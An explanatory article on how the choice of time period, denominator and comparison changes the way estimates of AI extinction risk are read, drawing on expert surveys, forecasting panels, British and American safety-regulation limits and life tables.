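# How the choice of time period, denominator and comparison changes responses to AI risk

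## How one risk gets several numbers

People who estimate the danger from artificial intelligence usually give a percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction or some lesser catastrophe. AI researchers often call this figure p(doom). It means little without a stated event and time period, and even then several wordings are equally correct. A 10% chance over ten years is also a chance of about 1% a year, and the same risk can be expressed as a number of expected deaths. Writers on risk disagree about which wording is the honest one to give the public. Psychologists have tested how much the wording matters in experiments, mostly on road accidents, floods and illness.

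Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, gave a much-repeated recent estimate. On 8 September 2026, US time, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios printed the reply the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and Maxwell (2026) embedded it in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

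The same belief can be expressed in several other units. If the danger were equal in every year of the decade, it would be a little over 1% a year, or about 1 in 95. Because the event kills everybody, anyone who would otherwise live to 2036 has the same chance of dying in it, more than 1 in 10. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance that all of them die means about 830 million expected deaths. Hubinger wrote "more than", so each of these numbers is a minimum. He gave none of them himself, and some critics would have preferred no number at all, including Gold (2026) in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*.

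### Years, decades and lifetimes

The *time horizon* of an estimate is the period it covers, such as one year, a decade or "by 2100". The *cumulative probability* is the chance that the event happens at least once in that period, so Hubinger's 10% is a cumulative probability over ten years. The *annual rate*, or hazard, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. *Lifetime risk* is the cumulative probability over one person's remaining life.

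To get from an annual rate to a cumulative probability, it is easiest to work out the chance that nothing happens. Call the annual rate h. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − h. If the rate stays the same, the chance of getting through T years in a row is 1 − h multiplied by itself T times, and the remainder is the chance that the event happens at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

A house with a 1% chance of flooding in any one year has about a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, because the chance that it stays dry throughout is 0.99^30, or about 74%. Adding 1% thirty times gives 30%, which is too high because it counts a 30-year period with two floods twice. Over a century, addition gives 100%, while the correct calculation, 1 − 0.99^100, gives 63%.

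Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, applied the formula to pandemics. They counted four in the last hundred years (COVID, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58), took 4% as the annual rate, and got a 33.5% chance of at least one in the next ten years. The result depends on the rate they chose. The Spanish flu fell just outside their window, and including it would have raised the rate to 5% and the ten-year chance to 40%. They also listed reasons to lower the estimate, such as better treatments, and to raise it, such as public reluctance to accept restrictions again after COVID.

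The formula can also be rearranged to find the annual rate, h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). Hubinger's 10% over ten years becomes 1.05% a year. Over fifty years, that rate would give a young adult a lifetime risk of 41%. Hubinger never gave that figure, and there is little reason to think he would accept it. Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves, so assuming the same risk every year simplifies the calculation but does not reflect his view.

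Time horizons can also change when forecasts are reported. Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which left a little over four years. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. Axios opened its report with a warning about "this decade" and attributed it to Coxon, Hubinger and a third colleague. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over Hubinger's ten years is about 4.4% by the end of 2030.

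### People and deaths

*Individual risk* is one person's chance of dying from a cause. *Societal risk* is the chance of an event that kills a stated number of people at once. The two differ widely for most hazards. Traffic kills people a few at a time, so a driver's chance of dying on the road is far higher than the chance of a single crash that kills a thousand. Extinction is an unusual case in which the two are equal, because it kills everyone.

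The probability of an event differs from the average person's risk of dying in it when some people survive. In the forecasting surveys below, an *AI catastrophe* is an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of people die within five years, while *AI extinction* is the death of all humans caused by AI. A 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills just over 10% of people gives the average person about a 1% chance of dying in it, whereas a 10% chance of extinction gives them a 10% chance.

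*Expected deaths* are the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, then added up. A 10% chance of extinction comes to 830 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that only just meets the definition comes to 83 million. A certain loss of 830 million lives and a 10% chance of losing everyone give the same total, although only the second could end humanity.

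All of these units depend on a *denominator*, which is whatever a risk is counted against, such as people, years, flights, or the X in "1 in X". Hubinger's estimate is 1 in 10 when counted per decade and 1 in 95 when counted per year.

### Framing effects

A *framing effect* is a change in judgement that comes from how someone states a fact. It can occur without anyone lying or reasoning badly. Few people who hear "1% a year" calculate the risk over ten years. They compare it with other yearly figures they know, and would compare a ten-year figure with a different set. Listeners may also assume that a speaker who picks the smaller-looking number thinks the matter is minor. So two people can each hear a true statement of the same risk and form different beliefs about it.

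Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), suggested that inside an AI lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety alarm. Tom's Hardware added its own comparison in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, with the subheading "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". A familiar danger that a risk is compared with, such as flying, is called a *reference hazard*.

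A statement is not a reframing if it changes the fact as well as the words. Newport's headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, includes no probability, so it makes a different claim from Hubinger's.

Framing also affects the experts who produce the estimates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 and asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave some respondents a set of future years and asked for the probability by each, and gave others a set of probabilities and asked for the years. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers either way, but respondents given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away.

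A second gap in the same survey is harder to classify. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all *tasks* by 2047, and a 50% chance that all *occupations* would be fully automatable by 2116. Grace and colleagues regard this as a framing effect only to the extent that the two questions describe the same event, and they list other explanations, including the different instructions that came before each question. Much of the disagreement over AI risk figures is ambiguous in the same way, so one has to check that the figures refer to the same event and date before attributing a gap to wording.

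### What current estimates measure

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe usually measure different things. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical work. For *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts about 24 areas of risk and set a much lower bar for catastrophe, which Axios explained in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Public figures often give estimates without a date.

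| Who | Event | Unit and time horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Death of all humans | Cumulative, ten years | More than 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe | Cumulative, by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, rapid AI progress | AI catastrophe | Cumulative, by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
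| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Cumulative, by the end of 2050 | 62% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Cumulative, five years, for each area of risk | At least 10% in 18 of 24 areas |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction | No date | 10–20% |
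| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

None of these people gave an annual rate. Much of the spread in their numbers comes from differences in the event they had in mind. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance of a harmful event by 2050 and, even with rapid progress, a 5% chance of a catastrophe by the same year. The MIT threshold is a million deaths or a large enough financial loss, while LEAP's definition requires roughly 800 times as many deaths. MIT Sloan describes the five-year period as a compromise, near enough for grounded judgement and far enough off to include risks that are still emerging.

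The LEAP figures also show how a time horizon changes a comparison. The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. In percentage points, however, the increase is less than one point by 2030 and eight points by 2100, so an advocate and a sceptic could each cite an accurate figure.

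Older surveys supply most of the figures that people still quote. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together subject specialists and *superforecasters*, people with proven records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Hadshar, writing with the institute, sets out the medians on AI:

| XPT medians, 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
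|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Here "extinction" meant a population below 5,000, which is slightly broader than everyone dying. The experts' 12% was their estimate for a catastrophe by 2100, and quoting it as their chance of extinction overstates that chance by a factor of four. The gap between the two groups reflected real disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, moved neither side materially. The forecasts for 2030 also cover different lengths of time, because 2030 was about eight years away in 2022 and less than five years away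 for the LEAP panel in 2026.

Grace and colleagues asked their 2023 respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures where people survive but lose control. Different groups saw different wordings of the question. The median answer was 5% for AI advances in general, 10% for a human inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for AI advances "within the next 100 years". Adding the 100-year limit to the general question left the median unchanged and lowered the mean only slightly, from 16.2% to 14.4%. Respondents may have expected nearly all the danger to fall within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the period, and their answers don't show which. The result for the general question alone can be reported as 5% or about 16%, because a pessimistic minority pulls the mean well above the median.

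One participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios did not make clear when the AI they described would arrive. The same objection applies to many personal estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero, with no date for either. No choice of time horizon could reconcile those two, but a missing date may explain the whole gap between estimates that are closer together. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the undated question to the audience of a Harvard book talk, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer was around 50% before the talk and 70%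 after it. They warn against comparing these figures directly with the researchers' 5%, because the audience had chosen to come and the added assumption may have pushed answers up.

Such comparisons are easy to make by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, wrote that AI researchers in the 2022 round of the same survey gave 10% for humanity losing control of advanced AI, "a figure close to the one Hubinger cited". The percentages match, but the researchers' figure covers extinction or disempowerment at any time, while Hubinger's covers the death of every human by 2036.

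## The case for yearly rates and the case for totals over decades

A safety engineer would object to comparing Hubinger's ten-year figure with the survey's undated one because the units do not match. Engineers state most dangers as rates, usually per year, so that they can compare them. Other people care more about the total. A family that buys a house lives with its risks for decades, and a country that adopts a technology it cannot withdraw accepts the danger for as long as the technology lasts. To them, a yearly rate makes a large commitment sound small, while engineers think a fifty-year total makes an ordinary hazard sound alarming, since almost any danger looks large over a long enough period.

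### Why regulators count by the year

Engineers favour yearly rates because they make it possible to compare risks. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put the average person's risk of dying from any cause at about 1 in 100 a year. It put the yearly risk of death at 1 in 387 for cancer, 1 in 16,800 for road accidents, and 1 in 1.5 million for gas explosions, fires and poisoning. A new risk must be stated per year to be compared with these figures. Regulators can also check yearly rates against each year's accident records.

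Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, turned the comparison into a rule. He recommended that the risk from nuclear power never exceed the everyday risks that people normally accept, which he put at about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, stress that Starr wanted engineers only to measure the risk, and thought that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

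Britain's limits came out of a public argument of that sort. After the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE later remarked that the word "tolerable" was new in this setting. A *tolerable-risk limit* is the highest probability of harm that a regulator or a public accepts, and the British framework has two boundaries:

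- Above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, the risk of death is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases.
- Below 1 in a million a year, for either group, the risk is "broadly acceptable".

Between these boundaries, people may run a risk in return for a benefit if the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. The framework is still in force. HSE said in June 2025 that it was moving the text to web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

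These numbers affect regulation less than they appear to. HSE calls them guidelines to interpret with common sense and admits that upper limits "rarely bite". Around 2000, British farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) killed about 1 worker in 13,000 a year and construction about 1 in 21,000, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The risk from gas accidents was below even the lower boundary, yet inspectors pursued landlords who skipped safety checks, because the victims were often young tenants with little say in the matter.

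Societal risk needs a separate limit. HSE treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from the oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament.

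American nuclear regulators also began with the dangers people already faced. Under a policy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living within a mile of it. Accidents then killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the allowed increase was about 1 in 2 million a year. Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers calculate the chances of the events that would lead to such deaths. The commission's benchmark for severe damage to the reactor core is less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. Its advisers added that the containment building should fail in no more than 1 in 10 of those accidents. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which is also the objective NRC staff used for a large early release of radiation (NRC,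 1997).

None of these numbers is a licence condition. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) shows how difficult such numbers were to work with. The commission had also proposed a guideline of 1 in a million per reactor-year for any "large release", and its staff then spent years trying to define the term. In 1993 they concluded that any workable definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and the commission let them stop.

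Aviation measures the risk of system failures per flight-hour. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be below one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure came from regulators' aim of reducing accidents caused by faults in aircraft systems from about four to fewer than one in every 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that a large airliner had about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal crash, and divided the allowance among them. The federation defends the hour as the unit because time of exposure "relates best to our lives".

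Judging a dam's safety takes two yearly figures, the chance that it fails and the expected number of deaths. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large federal dams in the American West, uses reference points of a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure and 0.001 expected deaths a year. It estimates expected deaths by multiplying the chance of failure by the number of people who would die. A dam above an empty valley could meet the deaths figure but not the failure figure. A dam above a town of 10,000 people with no time to escape would need a chance of failure below 1 in 10 million a year to meet the deaths figure.

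### Proposals to extend the limits to AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, often compares AI with nuclear power. Before a nuclear plant can run, its operator has to satisfy a regulator that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely. Russell thinks AI developers should have to do the same for the loss of human control, with a much lower limit on the probability because the harm would be much greater.

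Hubinger's estimate averages out to 1.05% a year, about 100 times the American nuclear benchmark for core damage and 1,000 times the objective for a large early release. Treated as a risk to an individual, it is about 100 times the British limit for the public and ten times the limit for workers. The nuclear comparison understates the difference, since a damaged core usually stays inside its containment and need not kill anyone.

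A limit on societal risk looks like the better model for extinction, but extending the British criterion that far gives a limit too low for any test or calculation to show that an AI company had met it. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (since withdrawn), the regulator's inspectors extended the criterion to larger accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. If the limit for 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year, the limit for 500 is 1 in 50,000, and the limit for 8.3 billion is about 1 in 830 billion. The regulator never meant its criterion to cover extinction. It applies only to major industrial sites, and HSE warns that it may not suit even a burst dam. But the calculation does show that any limit an AI developer could demonstrably meet would be very lax by the standards of a chemical works.

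Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make the fullest proposal for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might commit that releasing a model will not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. Like the engineers, they argue for common units. If a company measures the dangers of hacking and of biological weapons in the same terms, such as expected deaths, it can spend its safety budget where it does the most good. They also argue that fixing the number in advance makes it harder for managers to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable.

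Koessler and colleagues also describe problems with risk thresholds. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce a low estimate. Somebody also has to decide how far the benefits of AI, or the cost of safety measures, should excuse a higher risk. They conclude that thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them, and that governments have a better claim than companies to set the numbers. For now they would use risk thresholds mainly to choose *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. For example, a developer would estimate how well a model must be able to explain how to make a biological weapon before the risk crosses the limit, and then test for that ability.

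Koessler and colleagues give the British nuclear limits for the public as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million "per plant-year", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats the phrase. But the limits in the 2001 framework are per person per year. The two units give the same limit for somebody who lives near one nuclear plant, but the "plant-year" wording would allow twice the risk for somebody who lives near two.

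People can support established limits without believing that AI might end humanity. Khlaaf and Myers West call the extinction risk speculative and accuse AI companies of using it, along with talk of an arms race against China, to escape ordinary safety rules. They want AI in weapons and critical infrastructure to meet the limits that already apply to other safety-critical systems, and they want elected bodies, not companies, to set any new ones. They agree with Russell about who should have to prove what, but disagree with him about the main danger.

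Applying a limit requires an estimate to compare with it. Nuclear engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which they map each sequence of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of every step, and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI. Assessors work through a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands, such as a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, because the data do not support a single figure.

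The bands help with uncertainty about the numbers, but a deeper difficulty is that AI can't be analyzed like a power grid, which has parts with known failure rates. As Wisakanto and colleagues say, nobody can take a modern AI model apart in that way, and it may fail in ways its assessors never listed. It can also change through further training or a new release. Giving a pump an annual failure rate means assuming that it will behave next year as it does this year, which is hard to assume about AI.

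*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five other industries and finds that all combine estimates of likelihood with pass-or-fail requirements. An airliner must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines can keep out water and recover from flooding. It accepts only evidence that somebody can verify by measurement or test, so it excludes probability estimates. The paper suggests that AI developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance. It leaves the level of those limits to policymakers.

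Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers generally rely on capability thresholds, which show that a harm is possible but often leave out how likely it is. Many developers also measure *marginal risk*, the extra danger a model adds to a baseline, which may be the company's own previous model or a competitor's. If each release may be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can rise a long way without any company exceeding its limit. Ziosi and colleagues relay a comparison of this problem to a frog in slowly heating water. People who prefer totals make a similar complaint about annual rates.

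### Why others want the total

The case for totals over decades is that a risk figure should cover the same period as the decision it informs. People usually buy a house for many years. For land with a 1% yearly chance of flooding, American flood officials commonly also quote the chance over a 30-year mortgage, which is about 1 in 4. A later section describes experiments on floods and seat belts that test whether quoting the longer period changes what people do.

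The regulators' own limits also look less strict when the risk is added up over decades. A worker who spent 40 years at the British limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would have a 3.9% chance of dying from the job, or about 1 in 25. The American core-damage benchmark changes even more, because it applies to a single reactor. A hundred reactors running at exactly 1 in 10,000 a year for 40 years would have a 33% chance of at least one damaged core. Actual workplaces and reactors may do much better than their limits. Still, a government that builds a hundred reactors accepts their combined risk for as long as they run, and the rate per reactor-year does not show that total.

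For a technology that people cannot withdraw, the relevant period is longer still. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes the best-known case for using a century. It estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, so the risk of extinction from natural causes in any one century must be low, and Ord puts it at about 1 in 10,000. He thinks the danger from human inventions is far greater, and estimates the total risk at about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for the next hundred years, with 1 in 10 from AI alone.

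Ord's argument is about how long humanity could survive at the current level of risk. If the risk were 1 in 6 in every century, the average time to catastrophe would be six centuries, and the chance of lasting ten would be about 16%. So he thinks people alive now have to bring the risk down to a level that humanity could sustain, and keep it down. At a constant rate, 1 in 6 over a century is about 1 in 550 a year, and the part due to AI is about 1 in 950 a year. The AI figure is close to the highest risk considered tolerable under the British framework for workers in the most dangerous jobs, so someone who knew only the annual rate and that limit might think the risk was under control.

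The comparison with a worker's limit also leaves out Ord's main concern, which is that extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. A limit on individual risk counts only the deaths of people now alive. HSE, the British regulator, noted that there were no agreed weights for the fear of irreversibly harming future generations, and its numerical limits do not include any.

A yearly rate can look small even when the total over a century is large. In 2006 Nicholas Stern's review of climate change for the British government discounted the welfare of future people by 0.1% a year, to allow for the possibility that humanity would die out. Critics attacked the discount rate as too low, but it implies a chance of nearly 10% that humanity ends within a hundred years.

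An estimate of risk over a century is little help to a minister deciding what to do in this parliament, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts a hundred years ahead. But a forecaster can make such an estimate without knowing when the danger will arise. Ord based his 1 in 10 estimate for AI partly on expert opinion that there was about an even chance of AI agents outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He did not have to say in which decade that would happen, as he would have for an annual rate.

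### Regulators use both

Some safety rules limit risk over decades, although the best-known limits are yearly. Since 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency has presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 from a factory's air pollution is acceptable for the most exposed person, assuming that person breathes it for 70 years. The agency aims to keep as many other people as possible below 1 in a million. Drug regulators use a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 to set limits on traces of DNA-damaging impurities in medicines. American highway engineers design the main parts of a bridge for a 75-year service life, over which the chance that the load exceeds a part's strength should be about 1 in 4,300.

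Totals over decades make sense for some risks. Cancer can develop decades after exposure, so a death in one year is weak evidence about that year's pollution. A bridge designer makes one set of decisions, which affect the bridge's safety for generations.

| Hazard | Event | Unit | Limit, benchmark or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Death of one worker | Per person per year | 1 in 1,000 |
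| British industry | Death of one member of the public | Per person per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Major British industrial site | 50 or more deaths in one accident | Per site per year | 1 in 5,000 |
| US nuclear plant | Severe core damage | Per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| US airliner | One type of catastrophic failure | Per flight-hour | 1 in a billion |
| US Bureau of Reclamation dam | Failure of the dam | Per dam per year | 1 in 10,000 |
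| US factory emissions | Cancer in the most exposed person | Per 70-year lifetime | 1 in 10,000 |
| Impurities in medicines | Cancer in one patient | Per lifetime | 1 in 100,000 |
| US highway bridge | Load exceeds strength of a main part | Per 75-year service life | About 1 in 4,300 |

The figure 1 in 10,000 appears four times in the table and means something different each time. The American pollution limit is 1 in 10,000 over 70 years, or about 1 in 700,000 a year. That is about 70 times stricter than the British limit for the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. A writer who said that AI should meet "the 1 in 10,000 standard" would have to specify which one.

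The British framework sets yearly limits on risk, but an operator needs a total over the plant's remaining life to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The operator values each death avoided at the *value of a statistical life*, the sum governments use to price a small cut in many people's risk of death. It was about £1.65 million in 2008, according to the withdrawn guidance from HSE. Suppose a new valve halves the risk of death for 200 neighbours of a plant, from 1 in 20,000 a year to 1 in 40,000. That prevents 0.005 expected deaths a year, which is worth about £8,000. If the plant will run for 20 years, the valve prevents 0.1 expected deaths and is worth £165,000. The guidance mentions a suggestion that operators near the intolerable limit should spend up to ten times the benefit, which would be £1.65 million here.

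The British government's National Risk Register, which ranks emergencies such as pandemics, floods and terrorist attacks, uses periods longer than a year but shorter than a decade. It scores each emergency by its likely impact and the chance that a reasonable worst case happens within a set time, which was two years in the 2021 register. That December, the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning objected in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that two years was too short. The 2023 register used five years for accidents and natural hazards and kept two for malicious attacks.

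The change affects the ranking as well as the wording, because the register sorts probabilities into five bands. One band runs from 0.2% to 1% and the next from 1% to 5%. An accident with a 0.3% chance each year has a 0.6% chance over two years and a 1.5% chance over five, so it moves up a band although its annual chance is the same. It also rises relative to a terrorist plot with the same annual rate, which the register still counts over two years. The length of the period mattered less for AI, because the 2023 register treated AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, and did not score it as a separate emergency.

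### Does the danger recur?

People prefer different units because they disagree about what kind of danger AI is. A reactor is about as dangerous this year as last, so an annual rate describes its risk well, and the total over 40 years can be calculated from that rate. If advanced AI is similar, with some chance of disaster in each year that powerful systems are running, engineers can set a yearly limit and the only disagreement left is how high it should be. Ord's warning would then apply fully, because even a small yearly rate eventually adds up to near certainty if it never falls.

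Many people who worry about extinction expect the danger to come at one transition, when AI systems become more capable than people. They think most of the risk will be over if the transition goes well, and that humanity will not survive if it goes badly. This makes the risk more like that of an operation than that of a reactor. HSE gave the risk of death from surgical anaesthesia as 1 in 185,000 per operation, rather than per year, because the patient faces the danger during the operation. On this view, spreading a ten-year total evenly gives a yearly rate that may not match the risk in any actual year.

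Some views fall in between. Koessler and colleagues think the risks could come largely from a small number of decisions by companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. On that view the natural denominator is the decision, and the yearly risk depends on how many of these decisions companies make. Hubinger's concern about systems that improve themselves fits a single transition better, but he gave a ten-year total, which is compatible with either a yearly rate or a single transition.

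Delaying advanced AI by a year removes that year's risk for good if the danger recurs. If the danger comes only once, the delay just postpones it, unless people use the year to make the transition safer.

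## The case for stating each person's chance of dying

Some people who worry about AI think listeners most want to know how likely it is to kill them, and that the argument over years and decades misses this. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made the case to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them introduced AI risk through *longtermism*, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. Alexander thought this was a roundabout way to start, because it asked people to accept a disputed claim about their descendants in the year 30,000 before they heard about a danger that might arrive within their own lifetimes. He proposed saying more bluntly that "if you're under ~50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know."

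Alexander favored stating each person's chance of dying partly for tactical reasons. Almost everyone minds dying without needing a philosophical argument, so a listener who objects has to dispute the estimate, which he thought was the right thing to argue about. He also thought longtermists and sensible people with shorter horizons would nearly always support the same projects, because most of the danger falls in this century.

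The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, replied in a comment on the essay that nobody can tell which message will work without testing it. He cited tests by the research group Rethink Priorities. One of the three most popular messages was that any single threat might be unlikely in a given year, but that the odds of one's children or grandchildren facing one were "uncomfortably high". This is closer to Alexander's appeal to family than to an appeal about the year 30,000. But none of the three messages mentioned AI or the listener's own death, so the tests don't settle whether Alexander's proposal would work.

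### How the figure changes with age

Whether a given chance of extinction is large for one person depends on their chance of dying from other causes in the same period. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction in the next ten years, the minimum in Hubinger's estimate. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the number of 100,000 newborn Americans who would reach each age if the death rates of 2024 applied throughout their lives. Of the 98,027 who reach 30, 96,428 reach 40, so about 1.6% die in between. Of the 58,997 who reach 80, 25,811 reach 90, so about 56% die in between.

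To live through the decade, a person has to survive both AI and all other causes of death. If the two risks are independent, a 30-year-old's chance of surviving both is 0.984 × 0.9, or 88.5%, so the chance of dying is 11.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other ages and for an assumed extinction risk of 1%.

| Age now | Chance of dying within ten years, current causes | With a 1% chance of AI extinction | With a 10% chance of AI extinction |
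|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 6.5% | 15.0% |
| 70 | 24.4% | 25.2% | 32.0% |
| 80 | 56.3% | 56.7% | 60.6% |

A 10% risk of death from AI over ten years multiplies the 30-year-old's chance of dying in that period by seven. It raises the 80-year-old's chance by only about four percentage points, because more than half of people that age would have died by 90 anyway. The 80-year-old would also lose fewer years of life. Arias and colleagues put the average remaining life at 50.3 years for a 30-year-old and 9.4 years for an 80-year-old.

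Whether AI is "the thing most likely to kill you" therefore depends on your age as well as on the probability assigned to AI risk. At a 10% risk, AI outweighs all other causes of death combined until a person's late fifties, but at a 1% risk only until about 21. Sex matters too, since 2.2% of American men aged 30 die within ten years, twice the share of women. These figures are national averages, so AI would make up a larger share of a healthy 50-year-old non-smoker's total risk than the table suggests.

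Alexander did not explain why he chose 50 as his cutoff, but it fits a forecast he quoted, which gave an even chance of transformative AI by 2052. Someone who was 50 when Alexander wrote would be 80 by then, and about 63% of Americans aged 50 live that long.

If everyone is equally exposed to a disaster, each person's chance of dying is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the fraction of people it kills. The median expert on the LEAP forecasting panel gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. Since the definition of a catastrophe requires more than 10% of people to die, the forecast implies a personal risk of at least 0.5%, and as much as 5% if the experts mostly had extinction in mind. Telling people that their own chance of dying is 5% could therefore overstate it tenfold. The risk would probably also differ between people, because a pandemic or a famine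 would not kill at random.

### What governments would pay

Governments also put a price on personal risk, using the value of a statistical life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this method justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes than the United States now undertakes, even if future generations count for nothing. They are sympathetic to longtermism but think it asks too much, because if the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should impose huge costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove a government that did so.

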